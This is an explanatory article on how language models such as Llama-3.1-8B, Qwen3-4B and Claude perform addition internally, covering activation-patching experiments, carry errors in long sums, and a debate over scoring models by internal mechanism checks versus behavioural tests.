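In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for different kinds of addition, asking it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12, and later converts 14 to February. By contrast, the small networks trained on addition modulo 113 used circles on which 113 steps lead back to the start.

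Feucht and colleagues showed this by transplanting activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the predicted total, such as 14, or sometimes that total plus 100. Questions that had the same month as their answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers. Geiger and colleagues use tests of this kind to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect as making the matching change to the system.

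Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

The four studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| Study | Test of the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Replace everything outside the selected heads and neuron layers with average activations | The right answer's logit, relative to the highest, keeps 96% of its value |
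| Kantamneni and Tegmark | In GPT-J, keep 4,587 neurons and replace their inputs with fitted waves | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Feucht and colleagues | Remove all but 28 neurons in one layer | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |
| Anthropic | Trace 36 + 59 | No overall figure |

The highest figure, 86%, shows where the model does the computation, and only for problems it gets right. It reveals the least about the method the model uses. It is also easy to misread, because every other layer was still intact.

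### Heuristics or an algorithm

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of the circle of 10 in another. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons they studied form groups, one for each period. Each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle for that period, so neurons that each follow a narrow rule together compute something general. Claude's two paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its final digit, resemble this arrangement.

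A general procedure should handle all numbers in its range about equally well, whereas a collection of rules may leave gaps. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems answered incorrectly had no fewer matching heuristics than those answered correctly, but the heuristics added slightly less to the right answer's logit. Neither result shows which kind of method the models use, since a general procedure with noisy parts could fail in the same way. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as still missing.

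A model can have a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B fails on some questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from these failed questions into ordinary sums, the model produced the correct total (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, therefore credit a model with understanding only if it has sound circuitry, uses that circuitry reliably, and the circuitry controls the output.

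### Longer sums and borderline carries

Most of this work covers only short numbers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) still restricts its arithmetic problems to single-token numbers and answers, to avoid the complications of multi-token answers. A mechanism found under this restriction may not extend to long sums, which are too numerous to check exhaustively.

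*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sums in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes numbers one digit at a time. On 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers, about 86% of the digits it wrote were right. If errors were independent, only about one in five 11-digit answers would be entirely right. This score doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 add, because they are much larger. Scores for models that can run code don't show this either, because the model can use code to do the addition.

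The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must account for carries from columns it has not yet written. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. A small difference in this sum can change the carry, which would be 1 for 199 but 2 for 201.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity, 1.51 in the example, with random noise and then rounds down. From the pattern of errors, they estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A quantity 0.01 from a whole number would then give the wrong carry 42% of the time, and one 0.1 away 2%. The errors did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number. When the researchers pushed activations toward a larger or smaller carry, the output digit changed after a smaller push in borderline cases than in clear ones.

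The noise explains where errors occur better than how many occur. If the amounts are spread evenly between whole numbers, noise of this size should make about 4% of digits wrong, not 14%. Either the model also makes mistakes that the formula leaves out, or the noise is sometimes larger.

Wen and colleagues also tried to repair answers by reading each column's sum and the estimated carry from the activations and replacing digits that did not fit them. This raised accuracy to 89.6%. A related test showed that the carry is the weaker part of the computation. Supplying the true carry and reading only the column sum from the activations gave 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum and reading only the carry gave 90.5%.

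### Scoring a model by its internals

Habibi and colleagues propose giving language models a second score, for how they compute their answers. A researcher first states what information any reliable method for the task must use, then turns this into rules that each test example passes or fails. They tested the two copies of their database-query model, one trained with the schema that describes the database and one without it, against three rules:

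1. Changing the column name in the schema must change how strongly the model prefers the right name to a wrong one. The difference between the two logits has to change by more than 0.4.
2. Restoring the original activation for that word, in a single layer, must undo at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that most often works across the examples must also work for this one.

If the right name leads by 3 and changing the schema cuts its lead to 1, restoring the activation must bring the lead back to at least 2.8. An example passes only if it meets all three rules.

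The copy trained without the schema still passed more than half the examples. The gap between the two copies was widest when the researchers replaced a column name with a synonym. When they swapped in an unrelated word, two of the three kinds of test had pass rates of 75% and 70%, a difference of one example, since each kind had 20.

The wording of the rules may explain why the copy trained without the schema passed so often. The first rule counts a change in either direction, so an example can pass even if the correct schema word makes the model prefer the wrong name. The second rule is easy to meet in the earliest layers. The two prompts differ by one word, so restoring that word's activation near the start of the network almost restores the original prompt, whatever the network does with it later. In the copy trained with the schema, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes.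 Many passes may therefore show little more than the model reacting to a changed word.

Habibi and colleagues accept that their thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the mechanism is known. They also limit the proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm and exclude open-ended and creative writing.

An arithmetic task can have one right answer without having one intended algorithm. Claude adds 36 + 59 along two paths, one for the final digit and one for a rough estimate of the sum. Changing 59 to 58 mainly affects the final-digit path, while changing it to 49 mainly affects the estimate. If the two paths used different layers, a mechanism check that required the same layer every time could fail a model that adds perfectly.

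### The case for testing behaviour instead

Someone who only wants correct sums has no reason to prefer the school method to Claude's. For them, a requirement about a model's internals is useful only if violating it leads to wrong answers, which a behavioural test can check for directly.

Mechanism checks can also miss much of what a model does. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, and found several sets with little overlap. In other experiments on GPT-2, when researchers suppressed one attention head, heads in later layers performed its function instead. The result of checking one pathway may therefore not show how the whole model will behave.

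Targeted tests can also take less work. If Wen and colleagues' formula is right, about four fifths of the carry errors it predicts fall on the tenth of digits whose incoming amount is closest to a whole number. A tester who chose such sums would find these errors about eight times as fast as one who chose sums at random. Anyone who understands addition can write these tests without access to the model's weights, as with the tests of long carries that the Neural GPU failed. In Habibi and colleagues' demonstration, simply withholding the schema separated the two copies better than the rules did.

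Queloz and Beckmann reply that a record of good answers is a poor guide to an unusual case. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a test of diagnosis whether to trust its answer about this patient. She could look at how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know.

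Addition is much easier to test in this respect, because the tester knows which features make a sum hard and can check every answer. The doctor has neither advantage, so evidence about the model's internals would be more useful to her. But the rules for diagnosis would also be hard to write, since Habibi and colleagues say that rules are difficult to define for complex tasks without clear algorithmic steps.
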